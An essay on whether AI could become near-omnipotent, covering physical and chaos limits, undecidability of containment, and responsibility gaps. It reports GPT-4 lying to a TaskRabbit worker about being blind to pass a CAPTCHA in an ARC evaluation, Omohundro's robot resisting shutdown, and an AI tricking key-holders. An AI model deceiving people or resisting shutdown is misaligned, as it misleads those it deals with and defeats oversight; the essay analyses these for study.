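Nobody knows exactly how much computation a brain performs. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations a second would probably be enough to match it, and that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. A floating-point operation is one sum or product of two numbers, and an ordinary chip erases many bits to perform one. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the 20-watt machine could do about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is about 700 times Carlsmith's middle figure and seven times the top of his range.

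A machine can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses five million times as much. Engineers could also cool the computer to reduce Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, which falls in proportion to the temperature. In principle, they could avoid that minimum through reversible computing, which doesn't erase bits. Present chips use far more energy than the minimum, so for now the practical obstacles are engineering and money.

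Landauer's limit rules out infinite power, because a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of bit erasures. It does not rule out a large advantage over humans, but it does not show that a machine would gain one either, since a computer can perform a great many operations without doing anything intelligent.

The other two limits are even looser. Bremermann's formula allows about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer, and Bekenstein's allows about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits of storage for one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd imagines an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and computes as fast as physics permits. It would perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits, far fewer bits than Bekenstein's formula allows, because thermodynamics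 limits memory more tightly. From outside, it would look like matter at a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a small piece of the Big Bang.

Compressing the laptop until it was about to become a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but cut its memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Before compression, each bit could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the machine, so most of the work would have to be done in parallel. A designer therefore couldn't maximize both memory and coordination between the machine's parts.

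Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the whole universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. The calculation uses the fact that a system with energy E cannot perform more than 2E/πħ operations per second. Trying every possible 512-bit encryption key would take about 10¹⁵⁴ attempts, so some tasks that sound ordinary are impossible for any computer to finish by brute force. But an AI could probably read the encrypted file more easily by tricking someone who had the key.

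### The limit from chaos

The limits on prediction are much tighter. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a forecaster who measures the starting point almost perfectly loses track of the system fairly soon. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, shows this for a ball bouncing among three round disks. He leaves out friction, slopes and moving bumpers, all of which would make a real table harder to predict.

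Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles, bounce off in slightly different directions and drift apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, where L is the distance between the disks and R is their radius. If L is 5 centimetres and R is 2 centimetres, the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces, a starting error about as wide as an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² metres, or about 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

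Turning the formula around gives the number of bounces that a player can predict:

N = log(Δ/δ) / log 5,

where δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error the player can accept. The logarithm is what makes the ceiling so low. With Δ at 2.4 centimetres, a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces. A camera a million times more accurate, which could locate the ball to the width of an atom, allows twelve. Every further bounce requires another fivefold improvement.

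Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics. That seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball, because the uncertainty principle alone would permit errors as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram ball. This hardly affects his conclusion, since the extra seven digits of precision would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

The weather is a more important case. Simulations of the atmosphere are useful for a few days, but Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. The simulations have improved at a roughly steady rate, and Heninger and Johnson suspect this has required exponentially more computing power. A superintelligence would also need exponentially more computing power to keep improving forecasts at that rate. It might forecast well for a few more days, but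 it could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two years from now.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. A forecaster who can't say which days next July will be hot may still know how many hot days to expect. Heninger and Johnson add that for some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, and that human brains may be partly like this, since single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They suggest that if some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. They don't claim to know how much of the brain's activity is chaotic.

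The best reply to these arguments draws on how professionals play pinball. They catch the ball on a flipper, hit it up a ramp that returns it to the flipper, and repeat. Heninger describes this as avoiding the chaotic parts of the table and takes it as evidence of a ceiling on skill. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* answered that control usually consists of avoiding trouble. For example, people can survive the weather without forecasting it a year ahead, because they build roofs.

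Readers made the same point about Heninger and Johnson's essay. One wrote that intelligence is about doing things "to funnel the probability mass of the universe in intended directions", and another that a sensible machine would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. Several argued that chaos can even help, because a system that reacts strongly to tiny pushes is easy to steer for anyone who knows its state precisely enough. Others answered that the steering works only with constant corrections, and that other agents would be making corrections of their own. They suggested that these agents could also base some decisions on random numbers that the machine could not influence, which would make the weaker side deliberately unpredictable.

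*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if unpredictable systems made effective planning impossible, humans could not plan either, yet they have been to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence could not outplan people, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns that matter. Nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress suggests it is false. As an example of control without long-range prediction, the essay notes that rapid vibration can hold some normally chaotic double pendulums upright.

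Chaos therefore makes a machine with perfect foresight impossible. How much it would weaken a machine in conflict with humans depends on whether the machine's plan requires a long forecast, and a well-made plan would avoid relying on one.

### Problems no program can always solve

No computer, however fast, can solve certain problems, which mathematicians call undecidable. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The second program would run for ever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run for ever, so either prediction would be wrong.

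Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use Turing's result to argue that people could never guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. They imagine a program that runs another program, T, and then harms humans, so it does harm only if T stops. Anyone with a method for telling whether any given program would do harm could use it to find out whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which makes containing it at least as hard.

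Alfonseca and colleagues define containment strictly. A guard must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. A guard that kept the machine switched off, or blocked every action it could not prove safe, would let no harm through, and would fail the definition only because it also blocked harmless actions. The theorem rules out perfect sorting of harmful from harmless actions, but they accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate close to zero. In their 2016 preprint, they noted that people use phones every day without any proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They were less sure that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence.

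The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge that takes dangers from AI seriously, thought that the press had read far too much into the theorem. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the proof concerns a method for checking every possible program, whereas engineers need to check only the ones they build. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. The proof about superintelligence also assumes that such a system would run arbitrary programs, but engineers could design one that did not.

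A puzzle in the 2016 preprint now illustrates this reply. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, mathematicians had yet to settle about 40 of the machines with five internal states. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof that a computer could check, but the general problem remains undecidable.

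Other researchers have tried to build on the idea of a checkable design. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no one can test an arbitrary AI model for alignment with certainty, and they propose architectures that always stop after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this works for only one system at a time. He accepts that someone could in principle check a particular finite machine, though the check might take impossibly long. But he argues that no algorithm can certify all the finite machines that a self-modifying AI might become. He also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because any AI capable of auditing a fully general AI would also be fully general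 and would need its own supervisor. His paper is a preprint, and his conclusion depends on a strong definition of generality that includes open-ended self-modification.

The undecidability results usually cited as obstacles to human control also apply to the machine. A superintelligence runs on a computer, so it would have no general method for predicting what other programs will do, including rival AIs and its own improved successors. Omohundro expects an AI to protect its goals when it rewrites itself, but if Gumbau Mezquita is right, it could never have a test for this that worked on every possible rewrite. A cautious machine might therefore refuse some improvements, or it could do what CSER recommends to human engineers and choose only successors that it knows how to check. This would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

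Even if no one can guarantee that a machine will stay contained, the machine may still be unable to escape. Similarly, no bank can prove that its vault will withstand every possible burglar, but a particular burglar may still be unable to open it.

### Pinker's objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues against the idea of all-powerful AI in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning a collection of modules that each contain knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. He writes that people who fear AGI imagine an elixir that can solve any problem, and that they confuse a future machine with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them.

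Chaos theory supports Pinker's point about Laplace's demon. His more practical point is that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which takes time no matter how fast the computer is. A trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Pinker adds that without human cooperation a superintelligence would be an "impotent brain in a vat", since somebody has to build its processors and robots. This is close to Mueller's argument about supply chains.

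He also calls the disaster scenarios self-refuting because they require humans clever enough to design an "omniscient and omnipotent AI" but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine, in turn, would have to be brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

People who take the risk seriously have answers to most of this, though those below were not written in reply to Pinker. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay agreed that a superintelligence would not be omniscient but denied that we can infer much from this about how it would compare with humans. The reader imagined an AI that matched ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people working together at a hundred times human speed, with robot bodies to operate, but still could not forecast next year's weather. Another reader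 observed that an AI with no body could act by giving whatever answers would get people to serve its goals. Alfonseca and colleagues mention an experiment by Yudkowsky on this danger and a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to reduce it by letting a confined AI answer only yes or no.

Omohundro's chess robot is again the simplest reply to the charge of stupidity, because it could understand that its owners want to switch it off and still resist. Pinker holds that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, but a machine can balance only the goals it has, and training may not give it the right ones.

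Pinker's argument about testing is stronger. Engineers do test what they build, and over the twentieth century rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that there is a sharp break between weak and strong AI, so tests of weak AI may reveal little about strong AI. They agree with Pinker's advice about a truly unstoppable computer, which is "Don't build one".

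### Which claims the limits refute

Literal omnipotence is the easiest claim to refute, since Landauer's, Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits each rule it out for a physical machine. Under Landauer's limit, for example, erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy is physically impossible, though logically possible. Undecidability also rules out omnipotence, though less obviously. Every program either stops or doesn't, so a being could without contradiction know which in every case, and theologians could say that God does, but no computer can. These limits matter little to the claim that an AI could have near-unlimited power, because the physical limits are far above anything humans can do and undecidability restricts humans as well as machines.

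Chaos counts against near-unlimited power, but mainly against the claim that an AI could reach almost any goal. Some goals, such as planning a battle around the weather on a date two years away, would be out of reach. Human opponents face the same limit, so chaos gives them little protection beyond the chance to act at random. Pinker's point about the pace of experiments is similar. The time experiments take would delay a machine that needed new knowledge of the physical world, and a delay matters most if people notice what is happening and use the time.

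Only the economic limits bear directly on whether people could stop an AI, and they are also the least permanent. No discovery will remove Landauer's limit, but a company could automate a power station, a chip factory or a mine, and each such change would weaken Mueller's argument.

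## The ethical argument that talk of all-powerful AI excuses humans

Many ethicists complain that the picture of all-powerful AI hides human decisions, such as a company's decision to automate a power station. They worry that it encourages the following reasoning:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Nobody can control an autonomous machine with near-unlimited power.
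3. So no human is responsible for what such a machine does.

Critics think people pick up this argument's conclusion from the way others talk about AI, without noticing the steps that lead to it. They rarely accuse anyone of defending the argument in print.

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, takes a standard for responsibility from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who asked whether an organised group such as a company can be responsible for what it does. In their account, an agent is responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that present AI systems do not meet this standard. A machine with near-unlimited power would easily have enough control, but it might still be unable to judge right and wrong. In that case the machine would not be responsible and, if the argument above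 is sound, no human would be either.

### A gap that needs no great power

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the best-known argument of this kind without mentioning all-powerful machines. If a lorry hits a wall while working as its manual describes, people blame the driver. If the brakes failed without warning, people look to the manufacturer, because the driver had lost control. Matthias argued that neither answer is fair when a machine learns. A neural network, for example, changes its behaviour in response to data, and he held that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do. He concluded that neither can be morally responsible or legally liable for what it does. Society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

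Matthias's argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable, so a responsibility gap can arise even when the machine has little power. A hospital program that learns to rank patients by urgency might pick up a rule that nobody wrote and leave a man with a heart condition waiting for six hours. The program can only put names in order, yet by Matthias's reasoning there may be nobody to blame. Great power is also not enough to create a responsibility gap. A nuclear missile is enormously destructive, but it flies where its crew sends it, and nobody doubts that the people who launch it are responsible.

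Near-unlimited power would make a gap harder to close, though. After the first patient has waited too long, the hospital can switch the program off or start checking its rankings. If it does neither, it can hardly blame the program when a second patient waits. People who could not switch a machine off would never get this chance to take back control.

The gap also comes in degrees. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matthias holds that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The philosopher John Danaher called his paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but The Irish Times (2023) reported that the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools had helped start a lively debate about it. According to *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025), Robert Sparrow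 and Mark Coeckelbergh think the gap is real, Sven Nyholm thinks it is real but that people can close it, and Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs deny that it exists.

### Who put the knife in the robot's hand?

In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio focus on what people do before a machine starts running. They attribute much of the fear of uncontrollable AI to sociotechnical blindness, confusion about autonomy, and a mistaken view of how technology develops.

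They illustrate sociotechnical blindness with the stock market. A trading program is only lines of code until people connect it to an exchange, and its actions there count as buying and selling only because people treat them that way. In their view, a future where AI runs without humans is like a global stock exchange that trading bots keep going after everyone has lost interest in making money. The comparison works well for institutions, which depend on people to give them meaning, but it is less convincing for physical harm, since a flood drowns people whether or not anyone interprets it.

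Confusing computational autonomy with human autonomy affects responsibility more directly. People who hear that a machine is autonomous may imagine that it has free will and interests of its own, and then blaming it seems natural. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio say that the way AI researchers talk contributes to the problem.

They find this confusion in Omohundro's account of the chess robot, which kills to avoid being unplugged and robs banks to pay for computing power and chess books. They object that words such as "drive" and "self-protection" mean something different for a robot than for a person, and ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab someone, the robot would need a hand that could grip and steer a knife, software to control the hand, and sensors to locate the victim's vital organs. Somebody must have built these parts or given the robot the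 means to acquire them.

Even if Omohundro is right about how the robot would behave, it is still worth asking who gave it a dangerous goal as well as the knife. But a general-purpose system can do harm with much more ordinary equipment. Calderonio describes a test in which the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 a cloud server, a web browser and the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. The model showed no ability to copy itself or resist a shutdown. When it came across a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, the testers suggested hiring a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for small jobs. The worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, and the testers prompted the model to reason about its answer. It claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

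The testers supplied the browser, the goal and two hints, so Johnson and Verdicchio's question has a clear answer in this case. But nobody told the model to lie. A company that gives an AI a browser to book flights also gives it a way to hire and deceive people, perhaps without thinking of the browser as a weapon.

Before a superintelligence could exist, people would have to choose what research to fund, what machines to design and which tasks to hand over. It is a mistake to imagine the end of technological development and ignore these steps. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the nature of computation alone makes no future inevitable. They are right, but people can also bring about something that none of them chose, as drivers do when their separate decisions to drive cause a traffic jam.

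Mueller makes a related point with the example of an AI that controls the weather. He asks who governs the weather before asking what the AI wants. Rain that saves one farmer's wheat may ruin a neighbour's grapes, and one country might take the rain that another was waiting for. People would have to settle these conflicts, or choose to leave them unsettled, before they put a machine in charge. Anyone who talks only about the machine's wishes skips this political question. Still, the example works best for a machine that people appoint. If a machine seized control of the weather, it would be more useful to ask who left it able to do so than to ask who governs the weather.

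### Moral outsourcing

The social scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls the practice of blaming machines for human decisions "moral outsourcing". *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (Malik, 2023) illustrates it with the arrest of Randal Quran Reid. In November 2022, police in Georgia stopped Reid, a young African American man, on warrants from Louisiana for two thefts in New Orleans, though he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail, and his family spent thousands of dollars on lawyers. The warrants were based solely on a mistaken match by facial recognition software, which the police described as "a credible source".

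Malik lists the people whose choices put Reid in jail. Some built and trained the software, others deployed it, and others accepted the match, obtained the warrant and ignored Reid's protests. Saying that an algorithm jailed him would leave all of them out.

Reid's arrest is good evidence of careless trust in a machine, but it does little to show that talk of all-powerful AI excuses anyone. Facial recognition software has no goals, and nobody imagines that it could take over the world. The police also hid their use of the software instead of blaming it. Malik argues more broadly that fear of AI leads people to see the machine as the agent and humans as its victims. That may be true, but the arrest could just as easily have happened if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

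### Talos and the Golem

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, argues that the ethical risk of AI comes from displaced human responsibility, not from machine autonomy. He distinguishes *moral agency*, the capacity to act intentionally with an understanding of norms and accountability for the result, from *delegated agency*, which a machine has when people authorise it to act for a particular purpose within limits. A machine can have delegated agency without moral agency. Responsibility stays with the people who design it and delegate to it.

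He supports this by comparing old stories and early machines. For each one he asks what authority people gave the artificial agent, how they could stop it, and how it failed. In Greek myth, the bronze giant Talos circled Crete three times a day and threw rocks at approaching ships. He could not tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee, so the Cretans gave up justice for security. The sorceress Medea killed him by removing the nail that sealed his only vein. In Jewish folklore, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague made the Golem out of clay to protect the ghetto from attack. Every Friday evening he deactivated it for the Sabbath by removing the *shem*, the holy name that gave it life.

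Radanliev finds that artificial agents in these cases have limited autonomy, depend on human oversight and come with some means of stopping them. His choice of cases weakens the last finding. He leaves out Frankenstein's creature and *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play about a robot revolt, because he thinks they emphasise other themes, including a creator's responsibility, but they are also the famous stories in which the maker loses control. Talos is also an awkward example of human oversight, because the person who found the nail was helping the intruders.

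The stories therefore cannot show that people will always be able to stop a machine, but Radanliev's claim about responsibility doesn't depend on that. Whoever posts a guard that attacks refugees is responsible for the harm to them, whether or not the guard can be stopped by pulling a nail from its ankle. He goes too far only when he treats machine autonomy and human failure as rival explanations. If a man lets a vicious dog run loose in a park and it bites people, the dog's temper and the man's carelessness both explain the bites, but only the man deserves blame.

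### Ethics sinks

A machine can also seem to take the blame. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, define an "ethics sink" as a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they mistakenly treat something as a moral agent. Suppose a woman loses her housing benefit. If the office admits it does not know who made the decision, she can at least complain about that. If it tells her "the system" found her ineligible, that seems to answer the question of who decided. But the system cannot apologise or lose its job, and no official has accepted responsibility.

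Schmitz and Bryson deny that a digital system can be a moral agent in a bureaucracy, because holding someone responsible requires penalties the person wants to avoid. People value their time, freedom and rank, and cannot simply decide to stop caring about them. But an operator can delete a program's memory of a penalty, or remove its tendency to respond to penalties at all. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders have suggested that people could censure a misbehaving program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson answer that this does not hold the program responsible, just as swatting a fly does not hold the fly responsible.

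They add that people can enforce rules against one another partly because they have roughly equal power. By this reasoning, anyone who described a machine as all-powerful and also blamed it would be assigning responsibility to the worst possible candidate, since nobody could penalize such a machine.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks are avoidable because they result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution that uses it. Belief in unaccountable AI can also be self-fulfilling. If a government department assumes that nobody can ever explain an AI's decisions, it may not ask suppliers for a system that keeps proper records. When something goes wrong, there will be no records, and the department's assumption will appear correct. Schmitz and Bryson explain more specifically than most critics how a way of talking could produce a real gap in responsibility,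 but they offer this account as a possibility and do not measure how often it happens.

To prevent such gaps, they want institutions to keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure staff can check whether a system works correctly, and use AI only where it does not damage the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. Staff can check a system without understanding how it works internally. For example, if a program highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the program is right.

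This kind of checking gets harder as systems become more capable. An official can compare two short documents, but may not be able to judge a plan for the national economy that took a machine the equivalent of a thousand years of human thought. Schmitz and Bryson assume that bureaucracies will keep taking in laws and producing results that people can understand. A superintelligence might formally satisfy that assumption with a clear one-page recommendation and still leave officials unable to tell whether it was good.

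### Deference and technocratic theocracy

An official who can't check a machine's recommendation may follow it anyway. This deference comes before a decision and makes sense only if the machine is usually right. Using the machine as an excuse comes after something has gone wrong, and it works best if nobody could have stopped the machine. A person could believe that a machine is unstoppable without trusting any of its advice, so the two problems are separate.

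Uyar expects deference to a superintelligence to produce a "technocratic theocracy". It would resemble a theocracy because people would obey decisions nobody could explain, as believers follow a holy book. It would be technocratic because experts in science and technology would stand between the machine and the public. He thinks it would also become authoritarian, because the few people who controlled or influenced the machine would probably not tolerate dissent. In one of his examples, a superintelligence that has already eradicated several diseases faces a pandemic and calculates that sacrificing a small part of the population would save millions.

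If the machine had a long record of correct medical predictions, officials would have good reason to defer to its estimate of how many people would die. But that record would not show that it can answer the moral question of whether they may kill some people to save others. Uyar's warning is strongest when people give a machine authority over moral questions because it predicts well.

Uyar's own description also suggests that the machine would not rule alone. Experts would interpret its decisions, companies or governments would own it, and officials would carry out its orders. These people could do what they liked and say that the machine required it. His technocratic theocracy would then be a country-wide ethics sink, in which people could blame a supposed god for what they had chosen to do.

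He proposes teaching critical thinking, making AI development more transparent and preventing a monopoly on the technology. He would also consider a global law to keep AI out of political decisions unless it is completely transparent and explainable. He calls these measures necessary but not strong enough. Critical thinking will not help much if people cannot independently check a machine that is nearly always right. Preventing a monopoly might help more, because people could at least see where systems with separate owners give different answers.

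An official who follows a machine's advice is still responsible, because following it is a choice, just as following a legal precedent is. Schmitz and Bryson make this comparison and say that an official may cite either one as a justification but remains responsible.

### Tracing responsibility back

People are often responsible for things they could not control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car leaves the road, but earlier in the evening he could have stopped drinking or left his keys at home. He is responsible for the crash because it resulted from a choice he did control, and because he could have foreseen where that choice might lead. Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility *tracing*.

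Under tracing, humans may still be to blame for what an uncontrollable machine does, because the control that responsibility requires can come earlier. Even if nobody could control the machine once it was running, its builders could have chosen not to build it, and the people who connected it to a power grid could have left it disconnected.

Calderonio explores this reply with an imaginary car factory in which robots do everything after a human presses a start button. On a normal day the robots build the car that the designers planned, and he thinks it reasonable to hold the person who pressed the button responsible. On another day a part is missing, so the robots redesign the car and make a substitute from other parts. If the redesigned car hurts someone, Calderonio thinks it may be too much to blame the person who pressed the button for everything, because that person could neither foresee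 nor control what the robots did. He also denies that the robots decided to adapt, since they only executed a program that provided for adaptation from the start.

That last point gives the people who run the factory less of an excuse than Calderonio suggests. They bought robots that improvise, so they knew that the robots would do things nobody had planned. Suppose a company puts 10,000 delivery robots on the streets, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone during the year by doing something new. The company cannot say which robot will cause an injury, or how. But the chance that at least one will is

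1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent. Matthias is right that the makers of learning machines cannot predict every action, but they can often predict that some harm of a certain kind will occur. A responsibility gap remains where they had no reason to expect that kind of harm at all.

Calderonio's example also shows how tracing can lead to the wrong person. The worker at the button may earn the lowest wage in the factory and have no say in which robots it buys. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Clare Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for systems they could not really control. To avoid blaming such people, investigators have to ask who had the authority to change or stop the project, not only who acted last. Sometimes no single person had enough authority. List and Pettit's work helps in such cases, because if a company can itself be a responsible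 agent, it can be responsible for a product that none of its employees fully controlled.

Matthias has come to emphasise companies too. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the gap meant tackling firms such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is consistent with his 2004 argument, since a company can owe victims compensation and an explanation even when nobody deserves moral blame. Calderonio notes that civil liability often rests on a convention about who pays, which leaves open whether anyone is morally to blame.

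Tracing responsibility back to developers is easier if they believed AI could become nearly all-powerful, because that belief shows they foresaw the danger. A developer who had publicly warned that an AI could escape control could not plead ignorance, though one who had never imagined it might. Malik recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He asks why people who believed this would keep spending billions of dollars on the technology, and suspects that the warning was partly good for business. If they did believe it, their warning would count against them after a disaster, much as a dog owner's remark that his dog is sure to bite someone would count against him if he then let it off the lead.

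People who warn of superintelligence rely on the same reasoning. In the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the disaster depends on a human act, and their remedy is for people not to do it. They think nobody could control the machine, which is why they blame those who are trying to build it. Their claim is an accusation when someone makes it before the machine exists, and it begins to sound like an excuse only if the speaker treats the building of the machine as something that simply happened.

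A developer might answer that somebody else would build the machine anyway. This argument appeals to a different lack of control, over what competitors do, and it is partly right, since one company's decision to stop might delay a superintelligence by only a few months. But a getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers could easily have found another driver, and a company still controls its own contribution. The argument better supports holding governments responsible as well, since they can restrain all the competitors at once.

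### If people really could lose control

At the end of *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio accept that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and they say that this possibility is already quite real for certain systems. They add that turning machines off will have greater consequences the more that people depend on them. A city that ran its hospitals, water and electricity on a single AI could still turn it off, but many people might die if it did. The city would have lost much of its control even if the AI did not resist at all, so such a loss does not require an AI with near-unlimited power.

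Having conceded this, Johnson and Verdicchio cannot dismiss every warning about loss of control as a confusion. They still object to where people direct their fear. They want the public to worry about those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough, and their advice is to "follow the humans". Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of that. The two pairs still disagree about how likely a loss of control is and whether a machine could continue without people afterwards, which Johnson and Verdicchio deny and Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

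Responsibility may also become harder to trace as machines do more of the design work. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge that human decisions will become more distant from what an AI does as the technology develops. Suppose engineers build an AI that designs a second AI, which designs a third, and the third kills someone. The engineers might argue that they are no more to blame than a murderer's grandparents. But an adult grandchild is a moral agent who can take the blame. If none of the three machines is a moral agent, the blame stays with the engineers, especially if they knew that they were starting a series of redesigns. The critics' claim that machines lack moral agency therefore makes it harder for developers to escape responsibility. A machine that became a moral agent would give them a better excuse. Johnson and Verdicchio cannot rule out such a machine, because they think nobody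 has proved or entirely refuted the theory that human mental processes are computational.

The excuse would be true for some people. Children born after a permanent loss of control would have had no say in building the machine and no means of stopping it. The same goes for many people alive now, who have no influence over AI companies and little over the governments that regulate them. Saying that "humanity" is responsible for AI would put some of the blame on these people and reduce everyone else's share.

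Blame after the event would also achieve very little. Schmitz and Bryson hold that the purpose of holding people responsible is to maintain and improve society. When a bridge collapses, an inquiry can identify who was at fault, and engineers can build the next bridge differently. If a machine had permanently taken control, people might know who was to blame but be unable to act on it. Anyone who thinks such a loss of control is possible therefore has a strong reason to make developers answer for the risk before they switch the machine on.

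## Who describes AI as godlike, and what studies of those texts show

Some people do describe AI as godlike, a practice criticized for excusing people from responsibility. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes the investor Ian Hogarth, who said that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. It also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of his own day.

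Company leaders can promise godlike results without using the word "godlike". Lindsay (2025) quotes two of them in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks AGI "can solve what I call root-node problems in the world", such as curing terrible diseases and finding new energy sources. If all that happens, he expects people to "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else".

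Neither man claims that AI will be literally omnipotent, and both attach conditions to their promises. Altman's "theoretically" and "good governance" leave people with much to do. Someone who hears these promises along with Hogarth's warning may imagine a machine that can do anything and that nobody can stop, although the promises and the warning come from different people.

### Gods, golems and genies

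Such language is much older than the present companies. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) traces it through the history of the field. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called the machine the modern counterpart of the Golem. Allen Newell, who helped create two of the earliest AI programs, called computing "the technology of enchantment". Musa Giuliano also recounts a story, suspected to be a practical joke, about Joel Moses and Gerry Sussman, two AI pioneers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each had learned from his grandfather that he was descended from the rabbi who made the Golem, and had received the spell that would wake it. They wrote down their spells separately, and the two matched. Their teacher, Marvin Minsky, said his grandfather had told him the same thing, but he had not believed it.

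Wiener used magic to make a serious point about giving instructions to machines. In the story of the Monkey's Paw, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener thought that machines would carry out instructions just as literally. A machine told to win a war game might do so by sacrificing its own side, unless people had included survival in the definition of victory. His argument doesn't depend on magic or on an all-powerful machine, since a modest program can also do what someone asked for instead of what they meant.

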